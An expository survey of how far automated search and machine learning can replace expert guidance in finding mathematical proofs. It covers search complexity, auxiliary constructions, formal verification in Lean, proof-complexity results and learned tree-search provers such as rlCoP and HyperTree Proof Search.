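# How far automated search and machine learning can replace expert guidance in finding mathematical proofs

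## Proof search, auxiliary objects and the forms of expert guidance

Automated theorem proving, the branch of computer science that builds programs to find mathematical proofs, is about as old as artificial intelligence. Avigad's *Automated Reasoning for Mathematics* lists among its first products the Logic Theorist of 1956, which proved theorems of propositional logic, and the Geometry Machine of 1960, which proved theorems about plane figures. Avigad writes that for decades afterwards such programs had "almost no impact at all" on mathematics. That has changed. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, of the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open question about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) lists about ten other results from that year that came out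 of work with AI systems.

In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours suffice for any map. A computer checked the cases after a human strategy had reduced the problem to a finite number of them. Two decades later William McCune's program EQP searched through equations and settled a question about Robbins algebras that had been open since the 1930s. In both projects people decided what the machine should search and how, and it is still an open question how many of those decisions machines can now make.

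### Proof as a search

A mathematical problem typically has some assumptions and a conclusion, and a proof is a path from the assumptions to the conclusion. In *Outline of a proof-finding algorithm*, Gowers (2022) sets problems up for a program in the same way. For example, to prove that the square of an even number is even, we start from the assumption that n is even. By definition, n = 2k for some whole number k. Squaring both sides gives n² = 4k², and regrouping gives n² = 2 × 2k². So n² is twice a whole number, which means it is even by the same definition. Each of these four steps is a *move*, a step that a proof search may take from its current position.

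Those four moves were not the only ones available. From n = 2k, one could also cube both sides, or add 1, 2 or 3 to them. "Add the same number to both sides" is a *family of moves*, a rule with a parameter that gives a separate move for every number. The average number of moves available at each position is the *branching factor*, b. If a proof takes d moves, there are about bᵈ sequences of that length to try, because each extra step multiplies the count by b. With ten moves per position, there are 10,000 four-move sequences, which a computer can try almost instantly, but 10²⁰ twenty-move sequences. Trying all of those at a billion per second would take more than three thousand years.

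The number of possible move sequences in a board game grows in the same way. In *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) give b ≈ 35 and d ≈ 80 for chess, and b ≈ 250 and d ≈ 150 for Go. That makes roughly 10¹²³ sequences for chess and 10³⁶⁰ for Go.

An expert who can tell which three of the ten moves deserve attention at each step cuts the twenty-move search from 10²⁰ sequences to about 3.5 billion, which takes a few seconds to search. Shortening the path also helps. A *supermove*, a sequence of elementary moves that the search treats as one, lowers d but makes b somewhat larger.

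### The midpoint of the base

An *auxiliary object* is anything a proof introduces that the theorem's statement does not mention, such as a point, a function, a group, a new variable or a lemma. A small example from school geometry is the proof that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. We add the midpoint D of the base BC and join it to A. The smaller triangles ABD and ACD then have matching sides, since AB = AC by assumption, BD = DC because D is the midpoint, and AD belongs to both. Triangles with three matching sides have matching angles, so the angle at B equals the angle at C.

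*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to explain AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind program that pairs a deduction engine with a language model. Each of the engine's rules has the form "if certain relations hold among some points, then a further relation holds among them". Applied to A, B and C, such rules can produce only statements about those three points, so the engine cannot introduce D. It derives everything it can without proving the angles equal, then stops. The language model then proposes "D as the midpoint of BC", and the engine restarts with four points and completes the proof in two more steps.

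A program cannot try every extra point that could be added to a figure. Even three points allow three midpoints, three feet of perpendiculars and six reflections of one point through another, and each added point increases the options for the next. *Auxiliary* constructions can also have a free parameter, such as a point at any chosen distance along a line, which makes the choices endless. Trinh and colleagues describe this as an infinite branching factor. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) notes that many constructions are valid but only a few are useful. *Euclid-Omni* (2026), on another geometry system, says that finding useful ones is typically the hardest part of competition-level proofs.

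The same difficulty arises outside geometry. To show that there is a prime larger than n, the usual proof introduces a factorial, which the statement doesn't mention. It takes the smallest prime factor of n! + 1, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. Every prime up to n divides n!, so none of them divides n! + 1, and the factor must be larger than n. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) uses the step of taking this factor as a sample move for AlphaProof, another Google DeepMind system.

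Mathematicians call such a step a rabbit out of a hat, and Gowers (2022), in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?*, gives the phrase a fairly precise meaning. One clear case is a proof that fills in "there exists an x" with a term not present in the current problem state. *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, also by Gowers, describes a common way to find such a term gradually, which is to put a placeholder where the unknown object should go, carry on with the proof, and note which properties the placeholder would need. This works well for the isosceles triangle. Suppose some point D splits the figure into two matching triangles. For the sides to match, D must be equally far from B and C. For the angles at B and C to stay the angles in question, D must lie on BC. Only the midpoint of BC meets both conditions. The method does not explain why one would decide to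 split the triangle in the first place.

Whether a proof needs an auxiliary object also depends on the inference rules available. Around 320 AD, Pappus of Alexandria proved the same theorem with no extra point. He compared the triangle ABC with itself, read in the order ACB. Two sides and the angle between them match, so the remaining angles match. A program can find this proof from the given points alone if its congruence rule accepts the same triangle twice. Otherwise it needs D or something like it. ThatsMaths' *Pons Asinorum* (2012) traces a popular story, that a computer rediscovered Pappus's proof, to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who told the *New Yorker* in 1981 that he had produced the proof himself, "by hand simulation of what a machine might do".

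### Checked proofs and understood proofs

Mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language and leave out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A formal proof includes every step, in a language exact enough for a program to check. *Lean* is such a language, together with its checker. Its user, human or machine, sees a proof state, which consists of the current hypotheses and the remaining goals, and changes it by applying small programs called *tactics*. The tactics build a proof term, a data structure that encodes the whole argument, and a small trusted program called the *kernel* verifies that term. This suits automated search because a language model can guess tactics freely. Bad guesses waste time, but the kernel rejects any term that is not a proof.

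A kernel check establishes that a statement follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms in the file and its imported libraries. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* points out, the check cannot establish that the statement is the one somebody meant. For example, Lean defines 3 − 5 as 0 for natural numbers, so a carelessly written formula can differ in meaning from its textbook original, and the kernel will still accept a proof of it. A file can also use the keyword "sorry" in place of a missing proof or declare its own axioms, but a single command lists every axiom that a theorem relies on.

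The Lean Language Reference classifies unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", its word for code that may trick the user or exploit bugs. It recommends checking them with a stricter tool, which compares the proved theorem with a trusted copy of the statement and can run several independently written kernels. This check still assumes, among other things, that no bug affects all the kernels and that the trusted copy contains no human error. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI released a proof, with about 230,000 lines of Lean, that solutions of the equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. According to Liu, critics disputed whether the formal statement faithfully captured the informal one.

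A proof can be correct without being understandable to people. Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a Lean file of reportedly 17 million lines with a short explanatory note. Someone reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to finish it. Small theorems can have the same problem. Some older geometry programs turn a figure into polynomial equations and decide the theorem by algebra, which gives a correct verdict but no argument a geometer could read. Avigad (2026) holds in *Mathematical Understanding* that people ultimately look to mathematics for understanding, beyond true statements with good justification. Here, a *human-understandable* proof is one that a trained mathematician can follow, restate and reuse.

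Even a readable proof may hide where its ideas came from. Gowers (2026), in *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, complains that much of the literature is full of definitions and lemmas that seem to come from nowhere and turn out to be useful only much later. A reader can verify the n! + 1 proof in a minute and still have no idea how to come up with another proof.

### How programs choose their moves

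*Tree search* treats the problem as the root of a tree, and each move as a branch leading to a new position with its own possible moves. The simplest version tries every single move, then every pair of moves, and so on. With b moves available at each position, there are bᵈ sequences of d moves, which soon becomes too many to try. Beam search keeps only a fixed number of the most promising positions at each level. AlphaGeometry uses beam search to look for constructions, keeping 512 positions at each level.

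*Monte Carlo tree search* scores each branch of a search by sampling. From a given position, the program plays out many continuations to the end and averages their results. It explores branches with high scores more often, while still trying some it has hardly visited. The method suits Go because even a random game ends in a win or a loss. Random attempts at a proof nearly all fail, so the averages barely distinguish good branches from bad ones.

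A learned *policy* and *value* address that weakness. The policy narrows the search by estimating which moves are worth trying next. The value estimates how promising a position is, so the program doesn't have to search all the way to the end. Silver and colleagues combined the two with Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo, which beat the European Go champion by five games to none. In that match it evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than the chess computer Deep Blue had against Garry Kasparov. In AlphaProof, the policy proposes Lean tactics, and the value estimates roughly how many more tactics are needed to finish the proof.

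Expert knowledge can enter these estimates through their training data, even if no expert is present when the system runs. AlphaGo's policy first learned to predict human experts' moves in 30 million positions from a Go server. AlphaProof's network imitated about 300,000 steps from human-written Lean proofs before it practised on problems by itself. By contrast, AlphaGeometry's model trained on 100 million proofs that a program had generated from random figures, with no human proofs among them.

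*Language-model agents* are the newest kind of prover. Liu defines an agent as a large language model, which predicts the next piece of a text, together with a *harness*, the software around it that supplies tools, memory, checkers and helper models. In Rethlas, one of the agents in Liu's notes, one model writes a proof in English and a second looks for errors and gaps, without access to how the first arrived at it. This repeats until the second model finds none. The checker is itself a language model and can be wrong, which a kernel very rarely is. But the agent is not limited to a fixed list of moves, so it can propose a lemma, change the question or look up a paper. Gowers thought that models trained on published proofs would learn to guess and check, because papers leave out failed attempts. He expected them to struggle with research-level problems for that reason, a forecast that no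 longer holds after the results of 2026.

### Six forms of expert guidance

A person can contribute to a machine's proof before, during and after the search. It helps to count six contributions separately.

1. Posing the problem. Somebody picks a statement worth proving, often with good reason to think it provable. Over lunch in May 2026 the mathematician Ronnie Cheng told Liu about a newly finished paper whose main results OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro could not prove. Liu's agent Danus then proved them in about five days. It worked from statements that Cheng had already found and knew to be true.

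2. Fixing the representation and the moves. AlphaGeometry's formal language can express 75% of the non-combinatorial geometry problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad since 2000, and its deduction rules come from people. For AlphaProof's tests, experts translated past olympiad problems into Lean by hand.

3. Supplying auxiliary objects. Before learned models took this on, programmers wrote rules of thumb for adding points. Trinh and colleagues cite a set of 18. One of them runs: if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend AO beyond O to a point C with OC = OA. This is a geometer's experience in the form of code.

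4. Steering the run. An expert may read partial results, suggest a route or call off a bad one. Liu reports a problem in algebraic geometry that the agent Pharos solved in just under 20 hours with no intervention. With expert hints at the start it found the same proof in under 12.

5. Selecting and checking outputs. OpenAI released eleven preprints by an internal model on central problems in several fields. OSVerify, an agent built to referee proofs, found a nontrivial mistake in each. Experts confirmed the mistakes, and the main conclusions survived revision.

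6. Explaining the result. Rethlas took just under five hours to refute a conjecture about matroids, structures that generalise linear independence. The human authors then turned its counterexample into a general method, gave it a geometric meaning and used it to refute a second conjecture. The agent had not noticed that its construction bore on the second one.

A system can take over one of these contributions and leave the rest to people. AlphaGeometry chooses its own auxiliary points, but people designed its language and set its problems. "Autonomous" usually refers only to the fourth contribution, steering during the run. In Pharos and Rethlas, some of that steering had moved into the design. Pharos ran for 20 hours with nobody steering, but its harness contains a standing instruction to try every technique in the literature before inventing a new one. Rethlas carries files of advice modelled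 on the habits of working mathematicians, including building a toy example, looking for a counterexample and finding out why failed attempts failed.

Whether machines can replace expert guidance is too broad a question to have one answer. The answer for a particular proof depends on which of the six contributions people made, when they made them, and whether the proof would have been found without them. The last of these is the hardest to settle. A report of a single success can list what the experts did, but it cannot show how much of their help the machine needed unless somebody repeats the attempt without that help.

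## What theory says about searching without guidance

Some limits on proof search are theorems, so they hold however fast the computer is. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently showed that provability is *undecidable*, meaning that no algorithm can correctly tell, for every mathematical statement, whether it has a proof. Gowers, in *Announcing an automatic theorem proving project*, derives this from the halting problem, Turing's result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If an algorithm could always tell whether a statement has a proof, we could give it the statement "program A halts". If A halts, a record of its run is a proof. If A runs forever, the statement is false and has no proof. The algorithm would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

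Despite undecidability, a program can find a proof of any provable statement by checking every string of symbols in order of length until it reaches a proof. If the statement has no proof, the program never stops, and there is no general way to tell which of the two is happening. So no computable formula can give an upper limit on the length of a provable statement's shortest proof based on the length of the statement. With such a formula, the program could search up to that limit and then conclude that there is no proof. Avigad recounts that Turing also used undecidability to show that some arithmetical statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Otherwise, a program could look for a proof of the statement and a proof of its negation at once, and would always finish.

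A limit on length makes the question decidable, because there are only finitely many strings to try. But deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is *NP-complete*. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size (here n counts towards the size). The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most experts believe that no such method exists (that is, P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved it.

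The hardness can be seen in statements of the form "some choice of values makes this formula true", where each variable in the formula is either true or false. If the statement is true, it has a short proof that gives the values and evaluates the formula. If it is false, it has no proof. A fast test for short proofs would therefore solve the satisfiability problem, which Stephen Cook proved NP-complete in 1971. The values are an auxiliary object because the statement doesn't specify them, and the whole difficulty is in finding them.

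The search might be easier when a short proof is known to exist. *Resolution* is a natural proof system for testing this, because it has a single rule and most modern satisfiability solvers build on it. It works with clauses, which are lists of alternatives such as "A or B or not C". The rule lets us infer "A or B" from "A or x" and "B or not x". To prove a statement, we assume its negation and apply the rule until we reach the empty clause, which is a contradiction. This derivation is called a refutation.

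In *Automating Resolution is NP-Hard*, Atserias and Müller (2019) showed that the guarantee doesn't help in general. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can find a refutation in time polynomial in the size of the formula plus the length of its shortest refutation. Their proof turns any formula F into a second formula G, which encodes, roughly, the claim that F has a refutation of a certain length. If some choice of values satisfies F, then G has a short refutation, which shows line by line that each line of the supposed refutation of F contains a true alternative. This contradicts the last line, which is empty. If no choice of values satisfies F, then G has no refutation shorter than about 2 to the power √r, where r is the size of G. We could therefore solve the satisfiability problem by running an efficient proof finder on G and checking whether it finished in time.

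The construction also shows how much a hint can help. Someone who knows values that satisfy F can immediately write out the short refutation of G, while a program without them faces an NP-hard search for the same refutation. Atserias and Müller cite an algorithm that does better than brute force on formulas with n variables, at most three alternatives per clause and a short refutation. Its running time is exponential in roughly √n instead of n.

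### Three pigeons and two holes

In other cases no short proof exists, at least with the inference rules available. The pigeonhole principle says that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes with at most one pigeon in each. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that every resolution proof of it is exponentially long. Grosof, Zhang and Heule (2022), in *Towards the shortest DRAT proof of the Pigeonhole Principle*, note that leading solvers such as CaDiCaL and Kissat essentially search only for resolution proofs of this principle. They therefore need exponential time, however well they choose each resolution step.

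In the 1970s Cook avoided this with *extended resolution*, which adds a rule that lets the prover introduce a new variable as an abbreviation for a formula. With suitable new variables, the proof needs only on the order of n⁴ clauses.

The idea is already visible with three pigeons and two holes. Let pᵢⱼ mean "pigeon i is in hole j". Every pigeon has a hole, so we have three clauses:

p₁₁ ∨ p₁₂,  p₂₁ ∨ p₂₂,  p₃₁ ∨ p₃₂

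Here ∨ means "or". Six more clauses say that no two pigeons share a hole, for example "not p₁₁ or not p₂₁". For i = 1 and i = 2 we now define a new variable, writing ∧ for "and":

qᵢ₁ = pᵢ₁ ∨ (pᵢ₂ ∧ p₃₁)

We remove pigeon 3 and hole 2. If pigeon 1 or 2 was in hole 2, it moves to the hole pigeon 3 left. If pigeon 3 was in hole 2, no pigeon has to move. Then qᵢ₁ means "pigeon i is in hole 1 after any move".

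Pigeon 1 must end up in hole 1. If it was there already, p₁₁ is true and so is q₁₁. Otherwise it was in hole 2. Pigeon 3 then cannot have been in hole 2, so it was in hole 1, and p₁₂ ∧ p₃₁ makes q₁₁ true. This takes four resolution steps. The same argument gives q₂₁.

But q₁₁ and q₂₁ cannot both be true. Each can hold in two ways, which gives four combinations:

- If p₁₁ and p₂₁ hold, pigeons 1 and 2 shared hole 1.
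- If p₁₁ holds along with p₂₂ and p₃₁, pigeons 1 and 3 shared hole 1.
- If p₁₂ and p₃₁ hold along with p₂₁, pigeons 2 and 3 shared hole 1.
- If p₁₂, p₂₂ and p₃₁ hold, pigeons 1 and 2 shared hole 2.

The original clauses forbid all four, so we have a contradiction.

The detour shortens the proof only for larger problems. With three pigeons, we could just as well have tried pigeon 1 in each hole. The same definition turns a problem with n holes into one with n − 1 holes, using about n³ clauses, and n rounds of this give Cook's n⁴. In effect, the new variables allow a proof by induction. Krajíček, in *The Cook-Reckhow definition*, reports that Cook and Robert Reckhow introduced a related system, Extended Frege, to write this induction down smoothly.

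A short proof in a stronger system may still be hard to find. The extension rule accepts any formula as a definition, so every step offers infinitely many choices, and the clauses don't show which definition would be useful. Krajíček and Pavel Pudlák showed that an efficient method for finding nearly shortest Extended Frege proofs would break the RSA encryption scheme. Extended Frege and extended resolution can translate each other's proofs efficiently, so this result also applies to Cook's system.

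A different representation can remove the need for q. Hirsch (2026), in *Cutting Planes and other proof systems*, treats each variable as a number, 1 for true and 0 for false, and each clause as an inequality. Every pigeon is in at least one hole, so the six variables add up to at least 3. For each hole j, the pairwise conditions are p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ ≤ 1, p₂ⱼ + p₃ⱼ ≤ 1 and p₁ⱼ + p₃ⱼ ≤ 1. Adding them gives 2(p₁ⱼ + p₂ⱼ + p₃ⱼ) ≤ 3. The sum in brackets is at most 1.5, so as a whole number it is at most 1. The total for the two holes is then at most 2, which contradicts the minimum of 3. This argument introduces no new object and stays short for any number of pigeons. The cutting-planes rules make Cook's variables unnecessary, just as Pappus's congruence rule made the midpoint unnecessary, so an expert who picks the right representation may never have to supply the auxiliary object.

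Programs have made use of this. Grosof and colleagues describe specialised solvers that find pigeonhole proofs whose length grows like n³ in tests, compared with n⁴ for Cook's. One solver uses a stronger rule than resolution and needs no new variables during its search. Its proofs have about 3.3n³ clauses when converted to the standard format. Grosof and colleagues then used Cook's definition and a more compact encoding to build a proof by hand with about 2.5n³ clauses. People designed the stronger rules, but the programs used them to find short proofs without being given q.

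However, no known system does well on every formula. Some formulas about colouring graphs require exponentially long proofs in cutting planes. A proof system with short proofs of all true propositional formulas exists if and only if NP = coNP, which Hirsch lists as an open question.

### The price of doing without lemmas

Lemmas are the most familiar auxiliary objects, and logicians know how much longer proofs can become without them. In the 1930s Gerhard Gentzen proved that any proof in first-order logic, the logic of "for every" and "there exists", can be rewritten without lemmas. Lemma-free proofs look attractive for automated search because every formula in them is an instance of some part of the theorem. A program doesn't have to invent intermediate statements, which keeps the branching factor down.

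Avoiding lemmas can make proofs much longer. In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov independently published families of theorems that have fairly short proofs with lemmas, but whose shortest lemma-free proofs grow like a tower of exponentials, 2 to the power 2 to the power 2 and so on. The tower gets taller from one theorem in the family to the next, so no tower of fixed height bounds the lengths of these proofs. A tower of just five 2s is a number with 19,729 digits.

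Part of the growth comes from copying. Suppose a theorem rests on a chain of ten lemmas, where the proof of each lemma uses the previous one twice and the proof of the theorem uses the last one twice. Without lemmas, the proof has to contain 1,024 copies of the first lemma's proof. General lemmas make the growth much worse. A lemma that begins "for every x" can apply to an object that an earlier use of a lemma produced, so the number of separate cases can grow exponentially at every level.

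Banning lemmas therefore keeps b small but can make d astronomically large. (Similarly, some problems in group theory have only superexponentially long solutions when solved by elementary moves.) Statman and Orevkov designed their families to show the worst case, and banning lemmas may lengthen the proof of an ordinary theorem far less. But a prover that can never propose a lemma will, in practice, never be able to prove some theorems that have short proofs with lemmas.

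### Why people find proofs at all

Mathematicians regularly find long proofs despite all this, and with little backtracking. In April 2022 Gowers made this the starting point of a research programme. He argued that if P ≠ NP, no practical method can find proofs of arbitrary statements. Since people do find proofs, the statements they work on and the proofs they find must be a tiny fraction of what is possible, with much more structure than the formal definition of a proof requires. A program that exploited the same structure could find the same proofs with a small search. Gowers had already predicted in a 2017 talk, *How do human mathematicians avoid big searches?*, that computers would probably surpass people at finding proofs within a few decades.

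His programme discouraged any search that a human mathematician would not also need. CCIMI's *Human oriented automatic theorem proving*, a project page from a Cambridge mathematics institute, explains that this is because large searches can follow one another only a few times before the number of combinations explodes. For example, suppose a proof needs five ideas and each is one of a million candidates. Five million trials are enough if the program can recognise each correct idea separately, but it may need 10³⁰ if it can test the ideas only by completing the proof.

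The argument is persuasive, but the hardness theorems in its first step concern only the worst case. Most problems, or most of those people care about, could still be easy. Avigad credits automated reasoning with a significant impact on hardware and software verification, where many problems are NP-hard in general. Human success needs explaining only if people solve problems that the known algorithms cannot, as they did in mathematics for decades.

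Selection also explains some of the human success. Mathematicians choose problems that look within reach and drop many of them, and journals publish the attempts that succeed. Mathematicians also start from definitions and lemmas that thousands of other people took centuries to find. One person's search may be small because earlier mathematicians did much of the searching.

The argument also leaves open what the structure is. It can't simply be that people work on natural statements, because the pigeonhole principle is about as natural as a theorem can be, and it is exponentially hard for resolution but easy for cutting planes. Whether a proof is easy to find depends on the moves available, so an account of the structure would have to include which moves people use. Gowers (2023), in *What makes mathematicians believe unproved mathematical statements?*, offers part of an answer with a "no-miracle"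 principle, which holds that a surprising statement that is natural enough will be true only if there is a reason for it. This makes it plausible that there is something to find, but gives no method for finding it.

A more testable proposal is that human proofs come from a modest stock of standard moves, such as asking about a special case or recalling an obviously relevant theorem. In 2025 Gowers described an interface on which users build proofs only by selecting and clicking. If people can enter proofs of hard theorems this way, the available moves must capture at least some of the structure of those proofs. The result would still depend heavily on how the designers define "obvious". As a rule of thumb, they count a theorem as obvious to recall if ChatGPT suggests it early when given a fair prompt, so they already rely on a learned model for part of what the rules are meant to explain.

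The structure could also exist but be impossible to write down. Azerbayev (2022), in *Reflections on Timothy Gowers' Manifesto*, a reply from the day of the announcement, calls an algorithm "illegible" if it is so complicated that a person could hardly discover or program it. Vision, language and Go all seem to need illegible algorithms, since hand-written rules failed at them and learning succeeded. Azerbayev expects proof-finding to be harder than Go, though he allows that the space of human proofs might turn out to be simpler. He adds that if the human method were legible, teachers would have written down much more of it by now, yet students still learn to prove theorems mainly by doing exercises. The systems behind the 2026 results are learned, which supports his forecast about how such systems would be built but leaves open whether somebody could still find the rules.

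### Do machines only reuse human structure?

Jutla and Sharma (2026) argue in *Why Pure Reasoning is Not Enough* that people supply the structure that guides the search for proofs. A proof assistant checks steps, while a mathematician chooses the definitions, lemmas and intermediate goals. When a proof assistant discovers something, it is searching a space that a person designed. Learned systems such as AlphaProof draw on huge collections of human mathematics, which in their view makes these systems "pattern stores". They accept that language models are good at recombining known concepts, but doubt that the models can introduce new ones, as Henri Lebesgue did with measure and Georg Cantor with infinite numbers.

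Every program so far, including the pigeonhole solvers, has searched a space that people designed. How much this explains depends on the space. A fixed list of geometry rules leaves out most proofs, but Lean can express nearly all of mathematics, and extended resolution permits any definition. Designing Lean or extended resolution did not amount to finding the proofs that can be written in them.

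The part about learned systems fits AlphaProof better than AlphaGeometry. AlphaProof started from human-written proofs, while AlphaGeometry's language model trained on none. People gave AlphaGeometry its language and rules, but no examples of good constructions.

Language models are harder to judge because they were trained on so much text. Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He called the results extraordinarily impressive, but noticed that experts were often amazed at first and then decided that the approach was not very novel and that a specialist would have found it with a suitable hint. He tentatively suggested that the models draw on a great deal of knowledge and can try many unpromising ideas until one works. People seem to have a "nose" for progress that lets them prune the search drastically,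 and nobody can yet explain it. He thought the models had not quite acquired it, and that they had mostly settled famous questions by finding examples or counterexamples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis three months later was not of this kind, but the Lean file is so long that it is difficult to judge whether it contains a new method.

To test the claim that machines merely reuse existing ideas, Gowers suggests giving a carefully designed set of problems to weaker models that have had limited access to the mathematical literature. If such a model found an idea that its training data did not contain, the idea could not be a copy. Without this control, a defender of the claim could always say that the idea was somewhere in the training data. Gowers would also be convinced that a machine had gone beyond reuse if its proof surprised him as much as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem,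 which asks how many points a certain kind of grid can hold with no three in a line. That proof far surpassed all earlier bounds, used a method unlike anything he had considered trying, and prompted a flurry of further work. For Jutla and Sharma's version of the claim, the natural test is whether a machine can produce a new concept that mathematicians adopt and cannot reduce to old ones. This test would need a definition of "reduce" agreed in advance, because Jutla and Sharma count the gear as a recombination of the wheel and the lever, and by that standard almost any invention is a recombination.

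The best reply to the argument is that people reuse structure too. A mathematician who solves a problem with a known technique still has to see that it applies, and an expert's guidance often consists of seeing this. A machine that can do the same has replaced the expert for that problem, wherever the technique came from. Even the cap-set proof is barely an exception to such reuse. As Gowers points out, Jordan Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt took its key idea, the use of polynomials, from an earlier paper by Ernie Croot, Vsevolod Lev and Péter Pál Pach on a closely related problem.

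## Tree search with learned guidance in formal provers

In a search, recognizing that a known technique applies to a problem amounts to picking a good next move. Since 2016 researchers have built provers that learn from human proofs and their own earlier attempts which moves to pick. Many of them combine a learned policy and value function with Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaGo did, and run inside a formal system that checks every step.

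### One round of the search

*HyperTree Proof Search for Neural Theorem Proving* (Lample, Lachaux and colleagues, 2022) gives a Lean proof that n + k ≤ m + k for natural numbers when n ≤ m. The proof starts with a tactic, induction on k. A tactic either closes a goal or replaces it with subgoals. Induction leaves two subgoals, the case k = 0 and the step from k to k + 1. The paper's search program stores these goals and tactics in a tree, which it enlarges in rounds of four steps.

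1. Select. Starting from the theorem, the program follows the most promising tactic at each goal until it reaches a goal it has not worked on yet.
2. Expand. The policy suggests several tactics for this goal. The proof assistant runs them, and the program adds the valid ones to the tree along with their subgoals.
3. Evaluate. The goal gets the value 1 if some tactic closed it and 0 if every tactic failed. Otherwise the learned value model estimates the chance of proving it.
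4. Back up. The program passes this number up to the theorem and updates the running average of every tactic on the way.

To balance successful tactics against neglected ones, Lample and colleagues use a formula from AlphaZero, the successor of AlphaGo that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. At a goal g, the program picks the tactic t with the highest value of

Q(g, t) + c · P(t | g) · √N(g) / (1 + N(g, t))

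Here N(g, t) is the number of times the program has selected t at g, and N(g) is the sum of these counts over all tactics at g. W(g, t) is the total of the values that those selections sent back, and Q(g, t) = W(g, t) / N(g, t) is their average. An untried tactic gets Q = 0.5. P(t | g) is the probability that the policy gives to t before any search, and c is a constant that sets how much the program explores. (When several searches run in parallel, the program also counts visits that are still in progress.)

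For example, take c = 1 and a goal with three tactics and 16 visits so far, so that √N(g) = 4.

| Tactic | P | N | W | Q | Exploration term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 9 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.20 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.4 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 × 4/4 = 0.40 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08 | 0.28 |

The program selects B. A has the better average, but B has had only three visits and the policy rates it nearly as highly as A. Suppose this visit to B returns a value of just 0.1. B's average falls to 1.6/4 = 0.4 and its score to about 0.73, while A's score is now about 0.81, so the program visits A next. As a tactic gets more visits, its exploration term shrinks, and its average counts for more than the policy's initial rating.

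### How proofs differ from games

The rules of chess or Go give a finite list of legal moves, but a Lean tactic can contain any expression, such as "the smallest prime factor of n! + 1". The list of possible tactics is therefore infinite, and the policy has to write its candidates as text. Choosing a tactic can then include choosing an auxiliary object, but the search can also miss the right tactic entirely. Lample and colleagues point out that if all the candidates at a goal fail, the program has no information about where to look for better ones.

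Mistakes are also more harmful in proof search than in chess, where a weak move doesn't necessarily lose the game and playing on from it can still be informative. A tactic often turns a provable goal into an unprovable one, and the program may then spend much of its search budget trying to prove it.

The largest difference is that a proof must close every subgoal. HyperTree Proof Search, the method of Lample and colleagues, therefore selects all the subgoals of each chosen tactic at once. The value of a tactic is the product of its subgoals' values, so if induction leaves subgoals with values 0.1 and 0.5, its value is 0.05. Ordinary Monte Carlo tree search could instead treat the proof as a game in which one player picks tactics and an opponent picks the hardest subgoal, but it concentrates on the opponent's likely replies and may overlook a subgoal that looks easy but is impossible.

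Taking the product treats the subgoals as independent and lowers the score of tactics that leave many of them. AlphaProof instead passes only the hardest subgoal's value up the search tree, according to domrigby's *AlphaProof Paper*, notes on a blog post by Julian Schrittwieser, an AlphaProof developer. That value would be 0.1 here.

### From leanCoP to HyperTree Proof Search

The early experiments used leanCoP, a prover for first-order logic whose core fits into seven lines of Prolog code. Like resolution, it searches for a refutation. Each move connects the current goal to a clause that contains its opposite, and the other alternatives in that clause become new goals. Only a finite number of clauses fit each goal, so the program can list every possible move, as in a board game.

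Färber, Kaliszyk and Urban (2016), in *Monte Carlo Connection Prover*, ran what they believed to be the first Monte Carlo tree search in a theorem prover. Random continuations almost never ended in a proof, so they scored unfinished ones by how many goals were still open and how often the prover had proved those goals before. They first multiplied the estimates for all open goals, but one low estimate often reduced the product to zero, so they tried the minimum and several kinds of average instead.

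They tested the prover on a competition set with 400 test problems from Mizar, a large library of formal mathematics. The search solved 49 problems without guidance and 64 with it. A conventional version of leanCoP, which tries short proofs before long ones, solved 84. The guided search found 15 proofs that the conventional one missed, but random sampling with simple statistics could not yet replace a systematic search.

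In *Reinforcement Learning of Theorem Proving* (2018), Kaliszyk, Urban and colleagues removed the human-designed search rules from leanCoP, including the rule to look for short proofs first, which left a prover that picked its moves at random. They added Monte Carlo tree search and trained a policy and a value function on the program's own attempts, then repeated the cycle of proving and training several times. After every 2,000 rounds of search, the program committed to one move and continued from there.

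They trained this system, called rlCoP, on 29,272 Mizar problems and tested it on 3,252 others. Every version could make at most 200,000 inferences per problem.

| Version | Test problems solved |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 431 |
| Tree search without learning | 804 |
| Conventional leanCoP | 1,143 |
| rlCoP after training | 1,624 |

This is unusually well-controlled evidence for learned guidance, because the statements, the available moves and the number of inferences were the same in each row, and only the way of choosing moves differed. The trained version took about four times as long per inference, but extra time would not have closed the gap. Even with 20 times as many inferences, conventional leanCoP solved only 43% of the whole problem set, while rlCoP solved 50% of problems it had never seen.

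Kaliszyk and colleagues also trained the policy and the value separately, on a smaller set of 2,003 problems. Tree search without learning solved 770 of them. The best round with only a learned value solved 856, the best with only a learned policy solved 1,087, and the best with both solved 1,235. Learning which moves to try therefore helped more than learning to judge how promising a position was.

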